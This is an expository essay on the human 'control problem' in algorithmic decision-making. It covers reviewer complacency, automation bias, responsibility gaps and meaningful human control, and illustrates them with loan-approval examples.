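# Human Control and Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making

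## What the control problem is

Banks, courts and welfare agencies use algorithms to recommend decisions about people, and many of them have an employee check the recommendation before it takes effect. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a field study of small-business lending, describes one such arrangement. A model recommends whether to approve an application and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then holds a short online interview with the borrower and the colleague who handled the application, and makes the final decision.

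Suppose an officer in such a firm reviews forty applications a day. The model's recommendations have looked sensible for months, and the officer has approved nearly all of them. Then the model recommends a large loan to the owner of a small shop because somebody typed an extra zero into the shop's annual turnover. The wrong figure is on the officer's screen, and the bank statements that contradict it are one click away. The officer asks the usual questions, hears nothing alarming and approves the loan without checking the turnover against the statements. The owner now has a debt that the shop cannot carry. In this example, the officer is the reviewer, the person who checks a system's decisions and can change them. The shop owner is the affected person, the one whom the decision is about. Refusing or reducing the loan would have been an override, which the officer had the information and authority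 to make.

The control problem is the tendency of a person who supervises a reliable but imperfect system to become complacent, over-reliant or too timid to correct it. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues named it in *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019). Writers on AI safety use the same phrase for a different problem, which is how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves.

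Both parts of "reliable but imperfect" matter to the definition, because the control problem arises when a system works well enough that people stop paying close attention but still makes enough mistakes to hurt someone. If a system goes wrong every few cases, its reviewer stays alert. If it almost never goes wrong, and errs much less often than a good human expert would, an inattentive reviewer does little harm because there are so few mistakes to catch. *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* cites a 2018 paper by Banks and colleagues for the point that automation is most dangerous when people can nearly always count on it.

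### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea is much older than machine learning. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) set it out in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about how to support.

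Automation usually leaves the operator with two duties, which are to monitor the system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. People do both badly, and automation makes them worse at both. Something has already gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but months of watching have left them out of practice. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state, whereas an operator just summoned by an alarm has to act without it.

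The irony in the title of Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the human operator's contribution. As a corollary, Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

The part of the argument about emergency takeover applies only weakly to loan officers, because a loan application does not run out of control in seconds and an officer who is unsure can put it aside until the morning. It applies much more strongly to people who supervise trading systems. The part about monitoring applies to both groups.

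### Four limits of a human supervisor

As formulated in 2019, the control problem has four parts: the reviewer's capacity, attention, attitude and skill. Each fails through a different mechanism, so a measure that fixes one may not fix the others.

Capacity is how much a human mind can process. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The reviewer can only judge whether the output looks acceptable. If the organisation installed the system because human judgement was not good enough, the reviewer has no better standard for judging the output, and Bainbridge concluded that such a monitor has "an impossible task". High-frequency trading is an extreme example, since a system can execute many more trades in the time a supervisor needs to diagnose a fault, and some of those trades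 may exploit the fault. A loan officer has more time but faces a similar difficulty. When the officer disagrees with a model that combines hundreds of variables, the model may be wrong, or it may have picked up a pattern that no officer would see.

People lose attention even when a task is well within their abilities. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to Norman Mackworth's 1950 work, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms do not remove the need for monitoring, because someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators keep a written log, the other traditional solution, fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Prinzel (2002), in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace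 Operations*, drew on incident reports in a NASA database in which airline crews also described boredom and lapsing attention. The crews often attributed these to quiet, droning noise, monotony and familiarity rather than to tiredness.

As a system's record of good results grows, the reviewer starts to assume that it is infallible, stops checking, and detects fewer of its failures. The reviewer is acting on a belief that is reasonable most of the time, rather than suffering a lapse. Prinzel called complacency a natural result of automation that tends to work as its makers promised. In the same memorandum, Prinzel attributed several accidents largely to over-reliance on automation, including one in 1985 in which a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell out of control from 41,000 to 9,500 feet over the Pacific.

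*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who supervised AI agents, shows how quickly the belief comes back after a shock. These agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps on their own. Participants who had just seen an agent fail openly were more likely to catch a hidden defect in its next piece of work, but the advantage shrank if one correct interaction came in between. A bank that counts on an occasional embarrassing error to keep its officers alert should expect the effect to be brief.

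Timidity is also a problem of attitude. The writer Virginia Eubanks described caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk model to help screen calls to a child-welfare hotline and felt tempted to shift their own risk estimates towards the model's. They had looked at the case and formed a view but lacked the confidence to keep it.

Skill decays more slowly, so an organisation may overlook the loss for years. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects, and cannot tell whether odd readings come from the fault or the correction. Knowledge also fades, because people readily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge added that the first generation of monitors relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, which later generations would not have. In lending,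 this argument suggests the most concern for loan officers who joined after the model was introduced and have never assessed an application without it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the point to people who oversee AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct once it had passed its automated tests. It is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts and early studies. But the mechanism it proposes for agents is the one Bainbridge described for process plants, and nothing about the newer technology gives a reason to expect people to be immune to it.

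The four limits also reinforce one another. A reviewer who cannot follow how the system reaches its results has more reason to defer to it, and one who always defers gets no practice at deciding. Most experimental work since 1983 has focused on attitude.

### Complacency and bias, trust and reliance

Researchers divide the attitude problem into two behaviours. Automation complacency is failing to monitor a system because one assumes it is working. Automation bias is following a system's output over other available evidence, including one's own observation. The officer who never opened the shop's bank statements was complacent. If the officer had opened them, seen that they did not match the turnover figure, and approved the loan anyway because the model presumably drew on other information, that would have been automation bias. Anyone designing a review process needs to know which of the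 two is happening, because a screen that forces the officer to open the statements deals only with complacency.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured bias by testing a scheme in which an AI model handled the questions it was confident about and people handled the rest. It examined 122 questions that went to people because the model's confidence was low. The model was right on 46 of them and wrong on 76. One form of assistance from the model made people much more accurate than they were unaided when the model was right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. People who directly saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The scheme depended on independent human judgement for these questions, and showing people the model's answer took away much of that independence.

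Trust and reliance are also easy to confuse. Human-autonomy trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on an automated system when its failure would have bad consequences. Reliance is what the person does, accepting or rejecting the output. The two often go together, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* also checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when an agent had produced more code than they could reasonably inspect. People can do all of this without trusting the agent. An officer with a daily quota may distrust the model and still approve its recommendations, while another may trust it and still check every file because the bank's rules require it. A trust questionnaire therefore can't measure how much people check. A log of approvals records reliance, but not whether the officer agreed with the model or never looked.

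### Three positions a person can hold

The control problem takes different forms in practice depending on where the organisation has put the person. In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale of automation, from fully manual to fully autonomous. Two of its steps mark a lasting distinction. In Prinzel's summary, the computer chooses an action at both steps, but at one it performs the action if the human approves, and at the other it does so unless the human disapproves.

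A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person watching it intervenes. When that person is absent or distracted, the first kind of system is delayed, while the second goes ahead with every action.

In principle, that makes approval the safer design, and for rare, weighty decisions it probably is. The advantage shrinks as requests become more frequent. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who work with AI agents get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A reviewer in that state provides much the same protection as an inattentive human on the loop, even though the records show a human approval for every action.

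A person can also act earlier, by setting the rules the system will follow and leaving individual cases to it. Credit checks often combine this with case-by-case approval. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes checks that work like a traffic light. Green means a positive credit decision, red means rejection, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst. The analyst is in the loop only for the yellow cases, but whoever decided where yellow begins and ends influenced the outcome for all applicants. In financial trading, too, humans now largely set strategies and watch the system carry them out.

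People who set rules in advance can become complacent about the rules, even though they cannot lose attention while deciding a particular case. One algorithmic system in Washington, D.C., was introduced in 2004 and ran for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed this to a long-held assumption that the system had been rigorously validated.

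### What the experiments found

Until the early 1990s, the claim that automation makes people complacent rested largely on accident reports and argument. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They had to steer by hand and manage the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice when the routine missed one.

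The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it caught. Reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. In another condition, participants who had nothing to do except monitor detected failures very efficiently, and equally well whether reliability was constant or changing.

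The constant condition in this work included a routine that was consistently poor as well as one that was consistently good, so the comparison shows the effect of a steady level of reliability rather than a high one. This is slightly narrower than the claim people often cite the work to prove, that reliability lowers vigilance. That broader claim depends on separate research, which found that operators generally catch more failures when the automation is less reliable. The effect of steadiness may be the more worrying finding for a bank, because its model behaves in much the same way from week to week.

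The good performance of people who only monitored need not contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching. The sessions lasted 30 minutes, which is roughly where that limit falls, and the vigilance studies concerned displays on which almost nothing happens. The experiment also shows that other work draws people's attention away from the automated task. Loan officers are in this position, since they conduct interviews, answer colleagues and complete files while the model makes its recommendations. However, the experiment tested 40 people at a flight simulator, so applying its findings to a lending office is still an inference.

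In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and bias overlap and that attention is central to both. People who have manual tasks alongside an automated one favour the manual tasks because they believe the automated one will run properly without their attention. The effect reverses when the system is less reliable. Findings on workload differ. Bainbridge had quoted a 1972 observation that operators left most of the work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

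According to the 2010 review, automation bias produces two types of error when a decision aid is imperfect. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. The approval of the shop owner's loan was an error of commission. It would have been an error of omission if the model had been meant to flag implausible figures but hadn't, and the officer had taken the absence of a flag as clearance.

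The review found little support for the remedies that organisations usually try first. Both experts and novices succumb to complacency and bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent bias, even when people are explicitly briefed on the risk. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested that training people in how to distribute their attention might reduce complacency. Adding a second person helps less than one would expect, because bias affects teams too. When two people share a monitoring task, they also tend to make less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and sharing the task with a machine may have the same effect. A bank that responds to the shop owner's loan by promoting a more experienced officer, running a course and requiring a second signature has therefore chosen three measures with weak support. This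 is one reason why the more promising remedies start with choosing which tasks to automate.

A recent lending experiment suggests that instructions may be more useful than this verdict implies. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by an Arizona State University researcher in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This result is compatible with the finding that instructions cannot prevent bias, since officers can decide better on average and still let some of the model's errors through. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that instructions do no good.

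## Why a person should be able to overrule the system

The experiments on complacency and bias measure whether a person catches a system's mistakes. An organisation may want a reviewer for other reasons too, and a design that serves one purpose can be useless for another. Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a bakery owner a loan because turnover fell by half last spring. The file contains a letter explaining that roadworks closed the street for four months, and accounts showing that sales have since recovered. The loan officer has forty files to finish that day and signs the refusal without opening the letter. An officer with more time might have caught the mistake. The owner might also have got the loan by speaking to someone who could change the decision. These arrangements have different costs, and a bank can't choose between them until it has decided what the human control is for.

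### Four purposes of human control

The most familiar argument is that a person can correct the system's errors. It has three premises. The system makes mistakes that hurt people. A person can recognise some of them, usually because that person has information the system lacks. And the person can act before the harm happens. If all three hold, a power to override prevents harm. The first is true of any credit model. The control problem threatens the second, so a bank that relies on this argument has to give its officers the time and documents they need to find errors, and show that they do find them.

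When a decision harms somebody, there should also be a person who can explain it, accept criticism and put it right, which a program cannot do. It is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, so the organisation should keep at least one person with enough knowledge and power to answer fairly for the system. This need not be the person who reviews each case. A head of credit who chose the model, knows its weaknesses and can switch it off may be a better candidate than an officer with forty cases to review.

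The affected person also has a claim to respect. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) begins with the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin in 2013 but denied any part in the shooting. The judge ordered a report that used COMPAS, a commercial tool that turns facts such as employment, criminal associates and age at first arrest into bar charts of risk. COMPAS rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending on all three of its scales. When a company owns the formula, a defendant can dispute a fact in such a report but not how much it counted.

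The argument behind such cases assumes that people seriously affected by a decision are entitled to ask for the reasons and reply to them. A reply is of little use unless it reaches someone who can understand it and change the outcome, and a system can use only the kinds of information its designers provided for. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives the example of NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It screens the patient's whole record of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. The patient could explain this in one sentence, but the system cannot take the explanation into account. The patient therefore needs a way to reach a person who can consider the explanation and override the system.

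A person has a claim to be heard even when the system's decision is correct. *Why worry about decision-making by machine?* (2019) separates concerns about how a system reaches decisions from concerns about the decisions themselves. Correcting errors addresses concerns about the decisions, but giving people a chance to be heard addresses concerns about the process, so it is still needed when a model becomes more accurate.

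Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, disputes that people need reasons they can inspect, arguing that we often do well to follow guidance we cannot judge for ourselves. Patients do this with doctors, and so does a child who keeps away from a hot stove only because a parent said so. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, and thinks we should judge an opaque process by whether it achieves its ends. That is a good defence of an officer who relies on a well-tested model. It helps the bank less against the bakery owner, because Ferreira assumes that the process works and that its ends are justified, which is what the owner wants to dispute. Ferreira also accepts that we can, at least in principle, discuss other people's judgements with them, but cannot do this with an inscrutable algorithm.

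The last purpose is to protect the reviewer. Most writing on algorithms and autonomy is about the people affected by decisions, but Buijsman and colleagues look at the people who make them. They argue that professionals have an interest in governing their own work, which requires both competence and values that are their own. Long reliance on a system can weaken both, and regular independent judgement helps preserve them. On competence, they cite a 2023 study by Wessel in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. These findings are self-reported, but they fit older evidence on operators who lose practice.

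The evidence on whether a system can change its users' values comes from outside lending. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about social media with an AI assistant that was biased for or against it. Their posts tended to reflect the bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. A loan officer might likewise come to see any dip in turnover as a sign of bad management because the model has always treated it as one. But nobody seems to have tested this in lending, and a shift of opinion after one writing task falls short of a change in professional values.

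A button marked "reject" does little to preserve people's skills. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people their own work instead of having them correct the machine. They describe a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved a good deal of work. They also accept that some lost skills don't matter, since few people need the mental arithmetic that calculators have replaced. A loan officer's skill matters if the bank still relies on it. But the officer's interest in skilled work is a weak reason on its own to allow overrides, because any worse decisions would harm borrowers.

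### The responsibility gap

The argument from answerability assumes that somebody has enough control over the system to answer for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that for machines that learn, there may be no such person. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do. Operators who use the machine as described accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour.

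In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator's average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have foreseen or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame anyone. Society can then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face harms for which no one can justly be held responsible.

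In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the obvious solution of having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. The example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. This reasoning is too hasty for lending, where a bank may have plenty of officers and use a model because it is faster or more consistent. But Matthias also argues that supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow, which is close to Bainbridge's point about capacity.

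Some philosophers have replied to Matthias by looking for responsibility earlier. Matthias already allows that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling an adaptive elevator without proper warnings. Ferreira argues more generally that although nobody wrote the rules a trained algorithm follows, people chose its data, its objective and its role, and they can answer for those choices. Other philosophers think that AI makes many people responsible, so the difficulty is dividing the blame. In the bakery case, the candidates include the model's developer, the head of credit, the officer and whoever decided on forty files a day.

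Another reply is that people who use a machine for their own ends accept responsibility before they let it act. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) compares this to settling an important matter by tossing a coin. The person who tosses it knows that the result is random, and so can't blame the coin. Similarly, a bank that chooses to rely on an unpredictable model can't use the unpredictability as an excuse.

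Together, these replies narrow the gap considerably in lending. A bank can test a credit model before using it and keep it fixed between updates, which the owner of Matthias's elevator cannot do. Matthias objects that knowing a machine's error rate doesn't rule out particular errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible for them. But a bank that knows some of its refusals will be wrong can set aside money and staff to correct them. Some harm may remain for which no individual deserves blame. As Matthias notes, societies already spread the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

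### The moral crumple zone

A worse way to fill the gap is to blame whoever is nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse, and newspapers reported that the cause was human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

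The other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. American news reports still focused on the pilots' confusion.

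In May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the 2009 crash and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The verdict is not final, since Airbus (2026) has announced an appeal to France's highest court. It is compatible with Elish's argument, which concerned press coverage and public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, rather than legal liability. But it shows that even after 17 years, blame can move back from the operators to the companies.

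Elish picked cases to illustrate the idea, so we can't infer from them how common it is. Elish also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The manufacturer was blamed. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, and the technicians couldn't have known that the machine was at fault. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

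A wrongly refused loan rarely makes the news. More likely, the bank receives a complaint, finds the officer's signature on the refusal, and never examines the quota or the model. The reviewer then makes the system look accountable without making it so. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for empty reassurance that there is a "human in the loop", and quote Green's warning that oversight policies can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability. A bank can guard against this by writing down in advance what its officers can see, what they can change and how long they have, and it should not hold them responsible for more than that.

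### Tracking and tracing

Work on meaningful human control examines the difference between a reviewer who controls a system and one who is merely present. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition. Many writers start from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, uses it to discuss software that advises doctors.

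Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can be in the loop and still lack control. They may have too little information or too few options, for example when their only task is to press a button when a light comes on. They may also misjudge what the system can do. The authors propose two conditions that a system must meet.

The tracking condition requires the system, which includes the people who operate it as well as the software, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The condition is adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would make a decision if a relevant reason for it were present, and would not make it if that reason were absent. Both parts have to hold across a reasonable range of situations, because a system can be right for the wrong reason. For example, one image classifier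 distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An organisation therefore cannot meet the condition by having some people who understand the system and others who accept responsibility for it.

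In the bakery case, the relevant fact is that turnover fell for a temporary reason. A decision that tracks this fact would change if the fact changed. The officer would have signed the same refusal if the letter had described roadworks, a failing business, or had never existed, so the decision does not track it. If the bank had some other good ground for refusing, its decision would be right but would still not track this fact, just as the classifier reached the right answer without responding to what mattered.

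The bank might answer that its policy is to refuse anyone whose turnover has fallen sharply, whatever the cause. The decision would then track a human reason, though it would be the bank's reason and the owner would not accept it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war may have meaningful control over it, and is culpable for that reason. Meaningful control therefore does not guarantee a good decision, and people can disagree about which reasons a system ought to track. If the bank has such a policy, a more attentive officer would not help, because the owner's complaint is against the policy itself.

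At first sight, tracing also fails in the bakery case. The officer knows a signature carries responsibility but assumes the model's output reflects the letter, while the developer knows the model does not process letters but assumes officers read them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do.

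Now suppose that the head of credit knows that the model ignores letters, set the quota of forty files, and accepts responsibility for answering complaints about refusals. The head of credit then satisfies the tracing condition, and the officer's signature adds nothing. The officer may still bear some responsibility. People who work with a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. An officer who has known for months that there is no time to read the files has neglected their duty if they said nothing, but not if they objected and were overruled.

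The two failures need different remedies. More time per file might restore tracking, if officers use it to read. Restoring tracing requires someone to learn what the model leaves out and accept responsibility for it. But the framework is more useful for diagnosing failures than for measuring control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system should respond to reasons, but leave the level to be decided for each use.

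### If the system decides better

If the model is more accurate than the officer, letting the officer overrule it may seem only to add mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence for this worry from a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. In those studies, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two made results worse when the AI outperformed people and better when it did not, so human review could become more harmful as models improve.

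When a decision has only two possible outcomes, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a model accepts or refuses 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. If an officer overrides it 60 times and is right in 20 of those cases, the officer corrects 20 errors and creates 40, so the total rises from 50 to 70. If a more selective officer overrides it 20 times and is right in 15, the total falls to 40.

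Let *p* be the proportion of overrides in which the model was wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides reduce total harm only when *p* is more than one half. If correcting a wrong decision prevents an amount of harm *B* and overturning a right one causes an amount *C*, overrides reduce total harm when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *C* is four times *B*, officers have to be right in more than four-fifths of their overrides.

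This condition does not depend on the officer's overall accuracy. An officer who would do worse than the model on all 1,000 applications can still improve the results by stepping in only when they have information the model lacks, such as the letter about the roadworks. The review's findings don't rule this out, because they are averages across many kinds of collaboration. They also compare each combination with the better of the two partners, so a combination can fall short of that standard and still do better than an unaided person. But the objection is sound against officers who override on a hunch, and it grows stronger as the model improves. Above the better-than-human threshold, the level of reliability at which missed errors matter less than the errors avoided, the case for routine correction largely disappears.

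The other three purposes still apply, but they call for less overriding than one might expect. To keep someone answerable, a bank needs a person who can investigate and suspend the model, but that person need not change individual decisions. The bank can maintain officers' skills by having them assess old applications, where their mistakes affect nobody. Respect for the applicant does require that an officer be able to change individual decisions, but mainly when the applicant has asked for a review. The bank can limit the errors this adds by requiring the officer to identify something the model did not take into account. A very accurate model therefore weakens the case for having an officer approve every loan much more than the case for letting the bakery owner appeal.

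### What the affected person gains

The other challenge is that attention to the reviewer may do nothing for the person the decision is about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes this criticism of research on the control problem, which usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that even when a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgement, the person subject to it also needs room to understand, question and reshape it.

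Ji goes further and argues that AI systems can create an "illusion of opting". "Opting", a term from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, means facing a choice that will change one's life, may be impossible to reverse and closes off other lives one might have led. The illusion arises when an AI system leaves people with the appearance of such a choice but weakens their ability to make it. They pick from the options the system presents, without having had the chance to ask where those options came from or whether they want any of them. For example, if the bank's website shows that a smaller loan for a new oven would be approved, the bakery owner might take it and give up a plan to open a second shop. This looks like a free choice, but the bank's model strongly influenced which future seemed realistic.

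A right of recourse, a way to get an unfavourable decision reversed, would only partly address this. As Ji notes, recourse usually begins after somebody has set the goal. The owner can learn from it how to qualify for a loan, but not whether borrowing is the right way to build the business. Ji thinks the danger is greatest for disadvantaged people, who have fewer advisers and less room to recover from a mistake.

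One reply is that the affected person has power only if the reviewer does. The bakery owner can question the refusal, but it will not change unless somebody at the bank has the authority to change it. Ji's criticism does show that this authority is not enough. An officer who can override the model but has no contact with the owner will see only what is in the file, and in the bakery case the officer did not see even that. For the owner to benefit, the bank has to provide the reasons for the refusal, a way to respond to them, and a reviewer who must consider the response.

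Most lending also probably does not raise the deeper problem. Many applicants know what they want to buy and need only a fair decision about whether they can borrow the money. Ji's argument applies best when the system helps shape the plan itself, as an AI adviser might when someone is deciding whether to start a business. A loan officer's override comes too late to help in that case, because the person has already chosen what to apply for.

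Ji proposes three requirements for such cases. Systems should make clear what prediction cannot settle about a person's future. They should account for differences in people's circumstances, including how well they can absorb a mistake. When a path a system recommended turns out badly, institutions should repair the damage by keeping records of the assumptions behind the recommendation and offering a second chance. Ji defends these requirements on philosophical grounds and does not test them. The third is the easiest to apply to lending. A bank that recorded why it had steered the owner towards the oven could reconsider the second shop a year later without counting the first refusal against the application.

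## Choosing which decisions to automate

Zerilli and colleagues, who named the control problem, argue that before an organisation tries to make its reviewers more alert, it should avoid creating jobs that depend on alertness.

Their argument starts from the findings on complacency. People stop checking a system that rarely goes wrong, and training, warnings and a second monitor do little to change this, so an organisation usually can't rely on someone to catch a good system's mistakes. If a missed mistake could ruin a business or kill someone, the organisation should therefore wait for a system that makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert, or arrange the work so that nobody has to monitor it.

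Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the control problem can't literally be solved, only worked around, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. They cite an experiment from 2000 in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, and in the Arizona State lending experiment, encouraging officers to think critically helped. The argument requires only the weaker premise that no remedy is dependable enough to rely on for high-stakes decisions, and none found so far is.

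### Three ways around the problem

The most direct way is to leave a decision to people until a system passes the better-than-human threshold, after which it matters little whether anyone is watching. Zerilli and colleagues think that some parts of an ordinary car, such as the automatic gearbox, have effectively passed it. Drivers do not supervise their gearbox and almost never come to harm as a result.

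Alternatively, an organisation can use an aid that is plainly fallible. A poor aid can still help if it draws on information the person lacks. For example, a tool that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend uses patterns from far more records than a judge could read. If everyone knows the tool is often wrong, the judge still has to work out the answer and can treat the estimate as one more piece of evidence, like the opinion of an expert witness.

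This arrangement is less stable than it looks, because developers improve their tools. As the estimates become more accurate, the judge has more reason to defer to them, even though nobody decided that the tool should settle the matter. Zerilli and colleagues raise this danger themselves and urge great caution. The 1993 flight-simulator experiment gives another reason for doubt. It linked complacency to steady reliability rather than high reliability, so an unreliable aid may not keep people alert if its reliability never varies.

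Zerilli and colleagues consider dividing the decision between people and machines the most promising approach. At some borders, electronic gates check passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs look for drugs. The officers do work that needs them, and nobody has to watch the gates. But this works only if the gates are reliable enough to leave alone. If they make mistakes often enough to matter but too rarely to worry anyone, somebody has to monitor them, and an officer who is busy searching bags will do it badly. Each automated part must therefore pass the better-than-human threshold on its own. Dividing the decision makes that easier, because matching a face to a passport is much simpler than deciding who may enter a country.

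In this kind of complementary allocation, the person and the system each decide their own part. An allocation can also be dynamic, with work passing back and forth, as when a driver switches off cruise control and takes over the accelerator. This gives people practice, which slows their loss of skill. Zerilli and colleagues would allow it only where the person and the system are about equally good, because handing work to whichever is much worse at it is dangerous. A bank could have its officers assess a tenth of routine applications on their own if they did so nearly as well as the model.

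### How a better system can do more harm

Suppose, in an invented example, that a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year and can choose among three models. The number of wrong decisions that reach applicants depends on how often the model errs and on how many of its errors the officers catch:

missed errors = cases × error rate × (1 − share caught)

| Model's error rate | Errors | Share the officers catch | Missed errors |
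|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 3% | 300 | 20% | 240 |
| 0.5% | 50 | none | 50 |

Replacing the 10% model with the 3% model cuts errors by 70% but raises the number that reach applicants from 200 to 240, because the officers now miss four-fifths of them instead of one-fifth. The officers would have to catch a third of the errors to keep that number at 200. If they caught none, the model's error rate would have to be below 2% for applicants to be better off than with the 10% model. The 0.5% model is safer than the other two even though officers catch none of its errors.

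The shares of errors caught are made up, and a real bank's officers might stay more alert. If they still caught half of the 3% model's errors, only 150 would get through and the more accurate model would be better. The calculation also leaves out the right decisions that officers wrongly overturn. It still shows that a gain in accuracy can do harm, and that a bank can't tell whether it will from the model's accuracy alone.

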